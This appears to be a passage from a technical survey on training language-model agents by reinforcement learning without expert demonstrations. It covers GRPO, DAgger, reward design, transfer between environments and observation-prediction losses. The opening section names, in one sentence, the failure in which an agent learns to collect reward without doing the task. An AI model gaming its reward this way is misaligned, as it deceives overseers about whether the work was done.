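# Language-model agents that learn from environment interaction without expert trajectories: exploration, reward design and failure modes

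## How a language-model agent acts and is trained

A language-model agent is a large language model that acts in an environment, such as a command line, a website or a text game. The model chooses an action, the environment carries it out and returns the result, and this repeats until the task ends. Developers often train these agents on expert trajectories, which are full records of a person or a stronger model doing similar tasks. An agent can also learn from its own attempts, without expert trajectories. It then has to discover successful behaviour by itself, which is the problem of exploration, and a program or person has to judge whether each attempt succeeded, which is the problem of reward design. Training can also fail because the agent may get stuck repeating itself or learn to collect reward without doing the task.

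### One task, turn by turn

Suppose a folder holds one server log for each day of last week, and an agent should count the error lines in each log and write the counts to a file. In *Endless Terminals*, Gandhi, Garg and colleagues (2026) generated 3,255 tasks of roughly this kind and used a very simple agent loop. At every turn, the model receives the whole conversation so far, then writes some reasoning in plain language and one command. A shell, the program that interprets typed commands, runs the command inside a container, a sealed-off software copy of a computer. The model then receives the output and an exit code, a number that indicates whether the command succeeded.

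In the first turn, the agent lists the folder and sees seven file names, two of which have the extension for compressed files. In the second, it counts the lines containing "ERROR" with `grep`, a search tool. `grep` does not look inside compressed files, so it reports zero matches for those two without a warning. The agent writes the seven counts to a file, prints the file, sees seven well-formed rows and declares the task done. The final tests, which the agent has never seen, then run. Two counts are wrong, so the attempt earns a reward of 0. With `zgrep`, a variant that also reads compressed files, it would have earned 1. The agent receives no partial credit and no explanation. In Gandhi and colleagues' training runs, an attempt also ends after 16 turns or about 16,000 tokens (the words and word fragments a model reads and writes).

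The harness is the code that connects the model to the machine. It formats what the model sees, determines which actions it may take and trims the conversation when it grows too long. Harnesses differ a good deal. In *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*, Pi, Lam and colleagues (2026) ran their tests with Terminus 2, which sends keystrokes to a live terminal session and requires a structured reply from the model with an analysis, a plan, commands and a completion flag. In *Terminal Agents*, Bin, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue from a survey of the field that model, harness and environment jointly produce an agent's behaviour. A score therefore measures the combination, and two scores for one model under different harnesses are not directly comparable.

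### Policy, trajectory and return

Write $x$ for the task, $a_t$ for the action at turn $t$ (reasoning and command together) and $o_t$ for the observation that comes back. Before acting at turn $t$ the agent has seen the history

$$h_t = (x, a_1, o_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1}).$$

Its policy $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$ is the probability it gives to each possible action after that history, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable weights. An action is a string of tokens, so its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. The trajectory, or rollout, $\tau = (x, a_1, o_1, \ldots, a_T, o_T)$ is the record of the whole attempt. A verifier, here the hidden tests, assigns the trajectory a reward $R(\tau)$ of 1 or 0.

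The history records only part of the machine's state. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) models the agent's situation as a partially observable Markov decision process. The environment has a true state $s_t$, the action moves it to a new state with probability $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, and the agent receives only an observation $o_t = O(s_t)$. In a terminal, the agent sees printed output, error messages and the files it opens, but never the full file system or the list of running processes (Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2026, *ECHO*). The errors inside the two compressed logs were part of the state but never appeared in the history. Some papers, including *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026), use the word "state" for the history itself.

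Zhang and colleagues contrast this setting with the older way of applying reinforcement learning to language models, in which the model reads one prompt, writes one response, receives one score and stops. An agent's early commands change what it will see later, so its training has to aim at the attempt as a whole. The quantity to maximise is the expected return,

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

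the average, over the trajectories the policy produces, of the rewards $r_t$ along the way. The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. With a single reward of 1 or 0 at the end and $\gamma = 1$, a common choice for language models, the expected return is just the probability that the agent succeeds.

### Copying an expert, and how errors compound

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce given text. For agents the text usually consists of the actions in a stronger model's trajectories. Training minimises

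$$-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(\tilde a_t \mid \tilde h_t),$$

where $\tilde a_t$ is the expert's action and $\tilde h_t$ the history in which the expert took it. In other words, it raises the probability of every token the expert wrote. Each token carries a lesson, so the method extracts a lot from each trajectory, and it works. Pi and colleagues fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen3, an open model family from Alibaba, on synthetic terminal tasks. On the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 the model with 8 billion parameters (8B) rose from 2.5% to 13.0% of tasks solved, the 14B model from 4.0% to 20.2% and the 32B model from 3.4% to 27.4%.

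The weakness is that every $\tilde h_t$ comes from the expert's own run, while the deployed student acts in histories that its own actions produce. This mismatch is called covariate shift. An expert that always uses `zgrep` never leaves a false zero in the file, so its records contain no example of noticing and repairing one. Once a student makes a mistake, it faces a history that the training data did not cover, as *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026) also observes of weaker students that imitate stronger models. It is then more likely to make another mistake.

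How bad can it get? Suppose the student errs with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step as long as it is still on the expert's path, and that after its first error everything goes wrong. An error at step $t$ of $H$ spoils the $H - t + 1$ steps from there on, so the expected number of spoiled steps is at most

$$\varepsilon\,(H + (H-1) + \cdots + 1) = \varepsilon\,\frac{H(H+1)}{2}.$$

With an error rate of 1% per step and no recovery from errors, the bound on the expected number of spoiled steps is 0.55 in a 10-step task and 12.75 in a 50-step task, about 23 times as many for a task five times as long. *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) takes this quadratic bound, of order $H^2\varepsilon$, from the older literature on imitation. If the student could always get back on the path after one bad step, the figures would be 0.1 and 0.5. The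 quadratic bound is a worst case. In a terminal, an agent can often recover from a mistyped command by reading the error message and typing the command again, but it may be unable to recover a deleted file.

Li and colleagues tested for this effect in a 4B student model learning from a 30B teacher to repair real software bugs. At several points in training, they ran the student on 100 tasks and measured how far its token probabilities were from the teacher's in the histories the student had produced. The reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two agree exactly, first fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to about 0.126 as fine-tuning on expert trajectories continued. The student therefore did drift at this scale, but far less than in the worst case. The fine-tuning still doubled its success rate, from 11.2% to 22.9%, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of bug reports from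 public code repositories.

Most of that doubling came from the model learning to finish its attempts. The untrained 4B model submitted a repair in only 52.1% of its attempts, compared with 97.6% after SFT. Among attempts that ended in a submission, the share that fixed the bug rose only from 21.5% to 23.5%.

The classical remedy is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) introduced it in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* and tested it on two video games, Super Tux Kart and Super Mario Bros. The student helps choose the actions, the expert labels each situation that comes up with the action the expert would have taken, and the student trains on those labels. Under the method's assumptions, the error then grows in proportion to $H$ instead of $H^2$. Li and colleagues' version, in which teacher and student take turns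 at random and the teacher's share shrinks over time, reached 27.3% with the same 4B model, and its fix rate per submission rose to about 28%. But DAgger increases the dependence on experts, because it needs one available throughout training.

### The policy gradient

Reinforcement learning can do without the expert and work on $J(\theta)$ directly. The agent attempts tasks, and training shifts probability toward whatever it did in the attempts that scored well. One obstacle is that nobody can differentiate a shell. A short derivation, which Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, set out in full, gets round it. The probability of a trajectory is a product of two kinds of factor: the agent's probabilities of choosing its actions and the environment's probabilities of responding as it did. The logarithm turns the product into a sum. The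 environment's terms do not contain $\theta$, so they vanish from the gradient, and what remains is

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[R(\tau) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\Big].$$

The training program runs some attempts, works out for each one the change in the weights that would make its actions more likely, multiplies that change by the attempt's reward, and averages the results. It needs only the record of what the agent did and the final score, not a model of how the shell works.

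When the reward is 1 or 0, this update amounts to supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the agent's own successes. Li and colleagues write SFT and the policy gradient as one formula. SFT uses the expert's histories and actions and gives every action weight 1, while the policy gradient uses the agent's own histories and actions, with weights that depend on the reward.

The estimate is noisy, and failures contribute nothing to it. Subtracting a baseline $b$ from the reward, such as the agent's usual score on the task, reduces both problems. As long as $b$ does not depend on the action, the average gradient stays the same, because the probabilities of all possible actions sum to one and an equal push on all of them cancels out. The difference $R(\tau) - b$ is the simplest form of the advantage. Training then makes attempts that score above the baseline more likely and those that score below it less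 likely. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Gandhi and colleagues used, estimates the baseline with a second network, the critic.

### GRPO and a worked example

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, does away with the critic. The agent makes several attempts at the same task, and their average serves as the baseline. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the intuition as a comparison of several answers to one question. For $G$ attempts with rewards $R_1, \ldots, R_G$, the advantage of attempt $i$ is

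$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $\sigma$ their standard deviation.

Take the log-counting task and let the agent try it eight times. Two attempts use `zgrep` and succeed, and six use `grep` and fail. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The variance is $(2 \times 0.75^2 + 6 \times 0.25^2)/8 = 0.1875$, so the standard deviation is 0.433. Each success gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73 and each failure gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. (Software that divides the variance by seven instead of eight arrives at +1.62 and −0.54.)

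Every token the agent wrote in an attempt receives that attempt's advantage, whether or not it affected the result. Comparing attempts still limits the effect on actions they all share. If all eight attempts begin by listing the folder, that command gets two updates of +1.73 and six of −0.58, which cancel apart from differences in the length of the attempts. The choice of `zgrep` appears only in the successes, so its probability increases. A useless command that happens to appear only in the successes gets the same increase.

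Dividing by the standard deviation makes rare outcomes count for more. With one success in eight, the success gets +2.65 and the failures −0.38 each. With seven successes, the single failure gets −2.65 and the successes +0.38 each.

If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero, so the formula gives 0/0. Implementations either add a small constant to the denominator or skip the group, as Shen and colleagues explain, and in both cases every advantage is zero. The agent therefore learns nothing from the reward, however much text the terminal returned during the attempts. Eight successes also make every advantage zero, but then the agent has little left to learn. Groups in which every attempt fails are common on hard tasks. An agent with a 1% chance of solving a task has an 85% chance of failing all of 16 independent attempts. Shrivastava and colleagues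 report that often fewer than 15% of attempts succeeded when they trained an 8B model.

The advantages enter an objective that limits how far one batch of attempts can move the policy. Let $\rho_{i,k}$ be the probability that the current policy gives to token $k$ of attempt $i$, divided by the probability under the policy that produced the attempt. GRPO maximises

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{1}{|\tau_i|} \sum_{k} \min\big(\rho_{i,k}\hat A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,k},\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_i\big),$$

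where $|\tau_i|$ is the number of tokens the agent wrote in attempt $i$ and "clip" holds the ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. The original version also subtracts a penalty for drifting away from a fixed reference model, which several agent projects leave out; Gandhi and colleagues dropped the same penalty from PPO because it seemed to hurt performance.

A typical $\epsilon$ is 0.2. Suppose a token in a successful attempt had probability 0.10 when the agent wrote it. Training raises that probability, but once it passes 0.12, the clipped term applies and the token stops contributing to the gradient. In a failed attempt, a token with the same starting probability stops contributing once its probability falls below 0.08. The minimum in the formula matters when a probability has moved the wrong way. If the token from the successful attempt has dropped to 0.07, the unclipped term is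 smaller, so the gradient still acts to raise the probability. Shen and colleagues point out that dividing by $|\tau_i|$ gives a long failure a smaller penalty per token than a short one. This is awkward for agents, which can fail by repeating the same actions until they run out of turns.

An agent's trajectory contains both tokens the agent wrote and tokens the environment returned, but only the agent's own tokens enter the loss, because the environment's terms dropped out of the gradient in the derivation above. Applying the advantage to file listings and error messages would train the model to produce text it did not generate. The model still reads those observations, and every later action depends on them. Shrivastava and colleagues also apply the reward-based loss only to the agent's tokens, but they add a separate loss that trains the model to predict the terminal's output.

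### Test environments and pass@k

A few environments recur in the experiments. In *RAGEN*, for example, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained 0.5B models on Sokoban and Frozen Lake, which are small enough to control completely, and a 3B model on WebShop, which requires more knowledge of language and the world.

| Environment | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Does household chores in a simulated home that it knows only through text, such as putting a clean mug on a desk |
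| ScienceWorld | Carries out school-level science experiments in a text simulation |
| Sokoban | Pushes boxes onto targets in a grid; it cannot pull, so a wrong push may be final |
| Frozen Lake | Crosses a grid of ice with holes, where a move may slide in an unintended direction |
| WebShop | Searches a simulated online shop for a product that fits a written request, and buys it |
| AndroidWorld | Operates apps on an Android phone through the screen, with a program checking the result |
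| Terminal-Bench | Completes whole jobs on a command line, such as compiling code or configuring a system |

Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks, each with a written instruction, a container, a test suite and a reference solution. Small open models do badly on it. Gandhi and colleagues' best 8B model solved 6.7%, while they cite 42.8% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had a more elaborate harness and a higher turn limit. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 21 tasks (58.3%) in a 36-task subset. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since. Experiments on small models help show what a training method changes, but they provide little evidence of what the best agents can do.

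Because an agent samples its actions, it may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. The measure pass@k is the share of tasks that it solves at least once in $k$ attempts, and pass@1 is its ordinary success rate. Given $n$ attempts at a task with $c$ successes, the chance that a random selection of $k$ of them includes a success is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

For the log-counting task, with two successes in eight attempts, this gives 0.25 for $k = 1$ and 0.79 for $k = 4$. A high pass@k shows that the agent can find a solution, but a user benefits only if there is some way to identify a successful attempt among the $k$.

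Shrivastava and colleagues tested an 8B model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where it succeeded too rarely for the benchmark to measure a small improvement reliably. They ran each of the 89 tasks five times. Before reinforcement learning, pass@1 was 1.57% and pass@5 was 4.49%, or seven successes in 445 attempts, spread over four tasks. After GRPO, the figures were 2.70% and 8.99%, or twelve successes over eight tasks. The reported standard error of pass@1 was about 1.5 percentage points, which is larger than the gain, so this benchmark alone could not establish that GRPO had helped. On 100 held-out tasks of the same kind as the training tasks, with eight attempts at each, the same model's success rate rose from 34.2% to 54.9%, a gain too large to be plausibly explained by chance.

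## What it means to learn without expert trajectories

Strictly, an agent learns without expert trajectories if it trains only on its own attempts and no expert indicates which actions it should have taken. Some methods don't meet this definition in ways that are easy to overlook. Supervised fine-tuning and the policy gradient share a formula in which a weight multiplies each $\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$, and expert help can enter through the histories $h_t$, the actions $a_t$ or the weight.

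| What the agent trains on | Source of the histories | Source of the actions | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrations | A person | A person | 1 |
| Demonstrations by a stronger model | The stronger model | The stronger model | 1 |
| DAgger | Agent and expert together | The expert | 1 |
| On-policy distillation | The agent | The agent | Depends on the expert's probabilities |
| Own attempts, filtered by success | The agent | The agent | 1 for a success, 0 for a failure |
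| Own attempts, scored | The agent | The agent | The advantage |
| Own attempts, unscored | The agent | The agent | 1 for every attempt |

Only the bottom three rows meet the definition. (Unscored attempts have another use: Early Experience and ECHO train a model on what the environment returned after its actions.)

Training on trajectories filtered by success still relies on an expert if a stronger model chose the actions in them. In *Marathoner* (2026), a proprietary model attempts very long tasks, a filter discards the failed attempts, and a weaker model learns to imitate the rest before its own reinforcement learning starts.

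On-policy distillation is harder to classify. *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (2026) treats it as online imitation, in which the learner can query an expert during training. The agent makes all the attempts, so there are no expert trajectories, but the expert scores every action, and training pulls the agent's probabilities toward the expert's. At history $h_t$, the weight on a sampled action $a_t$ is $\log \pi_E(a_t \mid h_t) - \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$, where $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy and $\pi_\theta$ is the agent's. If the agent gave the action a probability of 0.10, the weight is +1.39 when the expert gives it 0.40 and −1.39 when the expert gives it 0.025.

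Reinforcement learning can also depend on previously collected trajectories, though less directly. *ProAS* (Ding, Wan and colleagues, 2026) trained 1.5B and 7B models on ALFWorld and WebShop and adjusted the advantage of each step with a graph of the task's sub-goals. It built the graph from successful trajectories collected beforehand and extended it with the agent's own successes. The agent never copies the collected trajectories, but the credit for an action in a successful attempt depends on whether the action matches a step in the graph.

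### Imitation without an expert

An agent can also imitate itself. The training software in *AgentGym-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) supports methods including AgentEvol, which repeatedly fine-tunes an agent on its own successful trajectories.

An agent can improve by copying its own attempts if the failures are filtered out first. Suppose it chooses equally often between two approaches, one of which works 90% of the time and the other 30%. In 100 attempts, the better approach produces an average of 45 successes and the worse one 15, so the better approach makes up 75% of the filtered data. If the model reproduces that share exactly, the next 100 attempts yield an average of 67.5 successes from the better approach and 7.5 from the worse one, which raises the better approach's share to 90%. After another round, it is about 96%. All of the improvement comes from the filter, because unfiltered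 data would contain the two approaches in equal shares, and copying them would on average change nothing.

With this method, the data can't include an approach that the agent never tries. The agent also learns nothing from its failed attempts, because the filter discards them. In the log-counting example, GRPO instead used the six failed attempts to make plain `grep` less likely.

### From text worlds to the "era of experience"

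*Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning* (Carta, Romac and colleagues, 2023) is an early study of language models learning online in a text world. The study turned BabyAI, a grid world with simple instructions such as "go to the red ball", into text and had Flan-T5, a 780M-parameter model, act in it. The prompt listed six possible actions, and the program sampled one according to the probabilities the model gave them. PPO then updated the model from a sparse reward. The average success rate over a mix of tasks reached 0.8 after 250,000 steps and 0.9 after about 600,000.

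Two years later, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) proposed a research programme based on this idea. They argued that imitating people produces competence but probably not superhuman ability in many important fields, and that useful human data is running out. They concluded that future agents should learn mostly from interaction, with "grounded" rewards that measure the consequences of an action, such as a student's exam results. They objected to human judges because a judge who scores an action before seeing its consequences cannot reward a strategy whose merit the judge doesn't recognise.

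However, Silver and Sutton's own leading example, the theorem-proving system AlphaProof, first learned from about 100,000 formal proofs by people and then generated a hundred million more through reinforcement learning. They also remark in a footnote that experience and human data are not exact opposites, since a dog learns entirely from experience but people are part of that experience. They are thus arguing for depending much less on experts, while leaving room for them at the start.

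### The help that remains

Xi, Huang and colleagues describe their agents as trained "from scratch", meaning without a preliminary stage of supervised fine-tuning. AgentGym-RL meets the definition above. Its 7B agent went from 42% to 89% on TextCraft, a crafting game based on Minecraft. On ScienceWorld, with a schedule that gradually allowed longer attempts, the score rose from 1.5 to 50.5, and a later version of *AgentGym-RL* gives the final score as 57.0. But "from scratch" is an overstatement, because the agents started as instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, which had already learned to follow written requests, and the 7B model could solve 42% of the TextCraft tasks before this training.

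Instruction tuning is dispensable, at least for some tasks. The survey *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) lists ToRL, which applies reinforcement learning directly to a base model to teach it to use computational tools. Pretraining is harder to do without. Carta and colleagues also trained a version of Flan-T5 that kept only its pretrained word embeddings, and it was still below 0.2 after 1.5 million steps. That version also had a different output layer, so the comparison is not exact, but the gap is very large. Pretraining text includes many tutorials and forum answers in which people explain how they did something, so an agent that tries `zgrep` on a compressed log was very probably trained on text describing that command.

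Somebody also has to choose the tasks and write the verifier. Whoever wrote the hidden tests for the log-counting task had to know the correct counts, or at least how to compute them. The agent receives this expert knowledge as a judgement on its result. Terminal-Bench tasks even come with a reference solution, but reinforcement learning on these tasks does not become imitation as long as the agent does not train on that solution.

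Hints in the prompt are easier to miss. BabyAI supplies a list of valid actions at every step, so the agent only has to choose from the list. Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, withheld such lists, so their agents had to discover by trial which commands the environment accepts.

Resets are also a form of help. GRPO makes several attempts at each task, and the environment must return to the same starting state for each one. AgentGym-RL includes a function that restores the web servers of WebArena, a set of simulated websites, after every attempt. A live website has no such function, so an order placed in the first attempt is still there in the second. Resetting to a point midway through a successful attempt helps even more, because the agent doesn't have to find the first half of the solution itself.

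### An expert that nobody taught

*Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces SCOUT, a borderline case of learning without expert trajectories. Trial and error takes a lot of computation for a language model, because each token it writes requires a pass through billions of parameters. SCOUT therefore leaves the exploration to "scouts", neural networks of about 10,000 parameters. The scouts receive the bare state of a puzzle, such as the grid in Sokoban, and learn by ordinary reinforcement learning on a CPU. A program then converts their games into text, with the space for reasoning left empty. The language model first learns to copy these games and is then trained by reinforcement learning itself.

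With Qwen2.5-3B, the average score over six kinds of puzzle was 0.18 before training and 0.38 after direct PPO. Copying the scouts raised the average to 0.73, and reinforcement learning after that raised it to 0.86. The better of the two kinds of scout averaged 0.83. On one version of Rubik's Cube, 200 training steps took 24.0 GPU-hours with direct PPO and 9.6 with the whole SCOUT procedure, mostly because a model that has copied games without reasoning writes much shorter outputs.

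Whether SCOUT counts as learning without expert trajectories depends on whether "the agent" means the language model or the whole system. The language model copies what the paper itself calls an expert. But no person or stronger language model demonstrated anything, and the system as a whole learned everything specific to the puzzles from interaction. Treating the whole system as the agent is more useful for someone who has no demonstrations. Someone who wants to know whether language models can explore has to look at the language model alone, and on that reading SCOUT is evidence that the 3B model explored badly.

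Even poor scouts gave the language model examples it could improve on. In a repeat of the experiment, scouts stopped after 10% of their training solved 34% of the cubes and 55% of the Sudokus. The language model solved 27% and 42% after copying them, then 60% and 98% after reinforcement learning. Direct reinforcement learning had reached only 14% and 6%. However, the approach needs an environment that a tiny network can master, with a compact state and a short list of moves, and a command line has neither.

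### Copying compared with trying

The most direct comparison of reinforcement learning and imitation is still a small one by Carta and colleagues in 2023, on the single task of walking to a named object. They trained one Flan-T5 model by reinforcement learning for 400,000 steps. They trained a second to imitate 400,000 steps taken by a programmed bot that always succeeds, and a third to imitate 400,000 steps taken by the first model after its training. They also tested all three with invented names for the objects and colours.

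| Training of the 780M model | Familiar words | Invented words |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Copying the perfect bot | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Copying the reinforcement-trained model | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Random actions | 0.30 | – |

Copying the bot, a perfect teacher, worked less well than practice. Covariate shift would predict this, because the bot's demonstrations never include recovering from a wrong turn. The margin is modest, though. The 99% confidence intervals for the copying models extend 0.07 or 0.08 either way, and the averages come from two training runs.

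The table is weaker evidence on transfer. Invented words lowered performance by nearly the same amount for the reinforcement-trained model (0.08) and the model that imitated the bot (0.10). The reinforcement-trained model did better on invented words mainly because it was already better without them. The third model's performance did not fall, although it had learned only by imitation.

Wang and Ammanabrolu measured how far demonstrations can replace practice. On TextWorld, a text-adventure game, 5,000 episodes of pure reinforcement learning gave a success rate of 88%. The untrained 1.5B model solved 17% of such tasks. When the model first trained on 60 demonstrations, it reached 85% after only 400 episodes. Each demonstration therefore saved about 77 episodes on average, though the final success rate was three percentage points lower. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much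 work a demonstration takes to produce. It takes almost none in a text game, where a program can generate the solution, but could take a great deal for a week-long software project.

### Transfer to unfamiliar environments

Two studies from 2026 trained agents by reinforcement learning in one environment and tested them in others. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo et al., 2026) used 3B and 7B Qwen2.5 models and five environments: WebShop, ALFWorld, TextCraft, BabyAI and SearchQA, where the agent answers questions using a search engine. In the environment where an agent had trained, its score rose by an average of 51 points for the 3B model and 41 for the 7B model. In the other four, the average gains were 3.3 and 3.4 points.

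Individual results differ widely from the averages. Training on SearchQA raised the 7B model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1, apparently because both tasks reward well-chosen search terms, whereas training on BabyAI lowered it to 10.3. Xi, Guo and colleagues attribute the drop to BabyAI's list of valid actions. In their account, the agent came to rely on the list, which makes learning easier in BabyAI, and chose badly without it.

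Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, found mostly losses. They trained Llama-3.1-8B in one of four environments for 150 steps and repeated each run three times. They also compared two starting points, a model that had only had 20 steps of reinforcement learning on WebShop and one that had been warmed up by supervised fine-tuning on expert demonstrations from ScienceWorld mixed with the model's own attempts at ALFWorld and WebShop. The table gives success rates in percent before and after reinforcement learning.

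| Trained on | Tested on | Test environment in the warm-up? | Without warm-up | With warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | WebShop | Yes | 34.4 → 15.0 | 38.3 → 34.0 |
| Sokoban | ALFWorld | Yes | 25.8 → 20.5 | 21.9 → 20.0 |
| WebShop | ALFWorld | Yes | 25.8 → 10.8 | 21.9 → 17.0 |
| WebShop | Sokoban | No | 12.5 → 12.8 | 14.1 → 9.0 |
| ALFWorld | Sokoban | No | 12.5 → 14.0 | 14.1 → 9.8 |

The warm-up protected the model's skills in the environments it covered and made its skills in the one it left out more fragile. Experts don't explain the protection, because the warm-up data for ALFWorld and WebShop came from the model itself and were not filtered by success. Liu and colleagues suggest that exposure to an environment is enough to consolidate what the model knows about it. Another plausible explanation is rehearsal, in which including the model's old behaviour in the data stops the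 rest of the data from overwriting it.

How well the model kept its other skills also depended on the training environment. Sokoban and ScienceWorld preserved them best and ALFWorld worst, so realism was not the deciding factor. Liu and colleagues noticed that the better environments had both long observations and long solutions. Four environments are too few to establish this pattern, so they tested part of it by inserting irrelevant text into the observations in half of the attempts. For the model without warm-up, this raised the WebShop score after Sokoban training from 15.0 to 24.8. However, the Sokoban score after ALFWorld training fell from 14.0 to 11.2.

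The simplest remedy may be to train in more environments. When Xi, Guo and colleagues trained their 7B WebShop agent further on TextCraft, it scored 82.5 there, slightly higher than an agent trained on TextCraft alone. Its WebShop score fell only slightly, from 86.5 to 86.3.

Both studies show that practice in one environment transfers poorly to others, but neither included an agent trained purely by imitation, so they don't show whether practice transfers better or worse than imitation. According to both studies' reviews of earlier work, the common belief that reinforcement learning generalises and fine-tuning memorises is based largely on single-turn tasks.

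### Whether to imitate first

The argument for a short imitation stage is that GRPO has almost nothing to learn from when an agent almost never succeeds. Liu and colleagues had this problem on ScienceWorld, where their 8B Llama model's success rate stayed near zero even after extensive reinforcement learning. They added expert demonstrations to address it, and reinforcement learning then raised the success rate by 20 points. The results from SCOUT and the TextWorld experiment also support a short imitation stage.

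Yet the ScienceWorld example is not conclusive, because the 7B Qwen agent in AgentGym-RL learned the same environment without demonstrations. Qwen's initial score of 1.5 was no higher than Llama's, so a better start does not explain its success. The two projects differed in base model and training setup, and it is unclear which made the difference. Llama may have needed longer training, or the task a different base model, rather than expert demonstrations. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning with only an outcome reward also worked for a larger model, raising Qwen3-14B's score by more than 50 points on AppWorld, a benchmark of long everyday tasks in simulated apps.

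Imitation can also cause problems that last beyond the first stage, as in the Sokoban results above. In Wang and Ammanabrolu's experiments, demonstrations from the wrong domain were worse than none, leading to collapse during the reinforcement learning that followed. A model that has closely fitted its demonstrations may also be slow to change its behavior. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this in models that control robots. Reinforcement learning from an imitation-trained start began at a higher level than plain reinforcement learning and was still ahead after a million steps. But it trailed two methods that kept using the demonstrations as a guide during reinforcement learning, and it coped less well when the tests required different movements.

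Before deciding whether to collect demonstrations, a developer can let the untrained agent try each training task a few dozen times. If the agent succeeds at least once on a fair share of the tasks, reinforcement learning has successes to learn from, and imitation mainly saves computing time. If it succeeds on hardly any, a few demonstrations from the same environment are probably worth their side effects, unless easier tasks or a better base model can provide the first successes.

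## Learning from observations when there is no reward

When every attempt at a task fails, GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from, but the environment has still returned an observation after each action. An agent can learn from these observations by training to predict them. Researchers have added this kind of prediction to supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and training without any reward, with results ranging from large gains to worse performance.

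### Feedback and reward

Feedback is anything the environment returns after an action, such as a file listing, an error message or a new web page. Reward is a score that training tries to increase. In the log-counting task, the feedback on the `grep` command looked fine, with seven numbers and no error message, but the attempt earned a reward of 0.

The same information can serve as feedback or as reward. Test results are feedback when an agent runs the tests halfway through a task and reads "2 failed", but they become reward when the training program runs the same tests at the end and converts the result into a 0. In *Thinking by Doing*, Shu, Cai and colleagues (2025) turn feedback into reward by multiplying the final reward by the share of actions that changed the environment's state, so a maze solved in 20 actions, five of them into a wall, earns 0.75. Their agents learn how the environment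 behaves from this reward and from a shrinking limit on turns, without training on the text of any observation. The formula is crude because stepping left and right in Sokoban changes the state every time and so counts as effective.

An agent cannot tell from feedback alone which result is good. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a web form that appears to go through, but the page does not show whether the agent filled in each field correctly.

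### Why predicting a result could improve the next action

The prediction loss for an attempt is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{obs}}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(o_t \mid h_t, a_t),$$

where $p_\theta$ is the same language model that chooses the actions, now continuing the text at the point where the environment's reply begins. Minimising the loss raises the probability of the reply that actually came.

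The policy gradient excludes observation tokens because the model did not write them. *Selective Rollout* (2026) also calls training on them destabilising, because unexpected text causes large jumps in the gradient. The prediction loss can include them because it is not weighted by the advantage, so the model learns to predict the environment's actual reply in both failed and successful attempts. Unexpected text is still a problem for this loss, and several of the methods below address it.

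A deployed agent never has to write observations, so training it to predict them can only help through the weights that prediction and action share. *TAPO* (2026), which adds this prediction loss to reinforcement learning, argues that the representations learned for prediction make the model more sensitive to the consequences of its actions. For example, a model has to represent the difference between compressed and plain files to predict that `grep` will report 0 for a compressed log full of errors. It can use the same representation when choosing between `grep` and `zgrep`.

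But the loss does not favour `zgrep`. A model could predict the output of both commands perfectly and still use the wrong one. It also needs something that connects consequences with goals, whether that is an expert's actions, a reward or what it already knows about such tasks.

### Early Experience: trying alternatives to an expert's actions

Zhang, Chen and colleagues start from expert trajectories, which they cut into pairs of a state $s_i$ (what the expert saw) and the expert's action $a_i$. At each state they carry out several alternative actions $a_i^j$ and record the state $s_i^j$ that follows each one. In one ALFWorld task, the agent must put two books on a bed and is standing at a desk with three books. The expert takes a book. Two alternatives, examining the desk and examining a drawer, return "Nothing happens."

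The first of their two methods, implicit world modelling, trains the model to predict these results:

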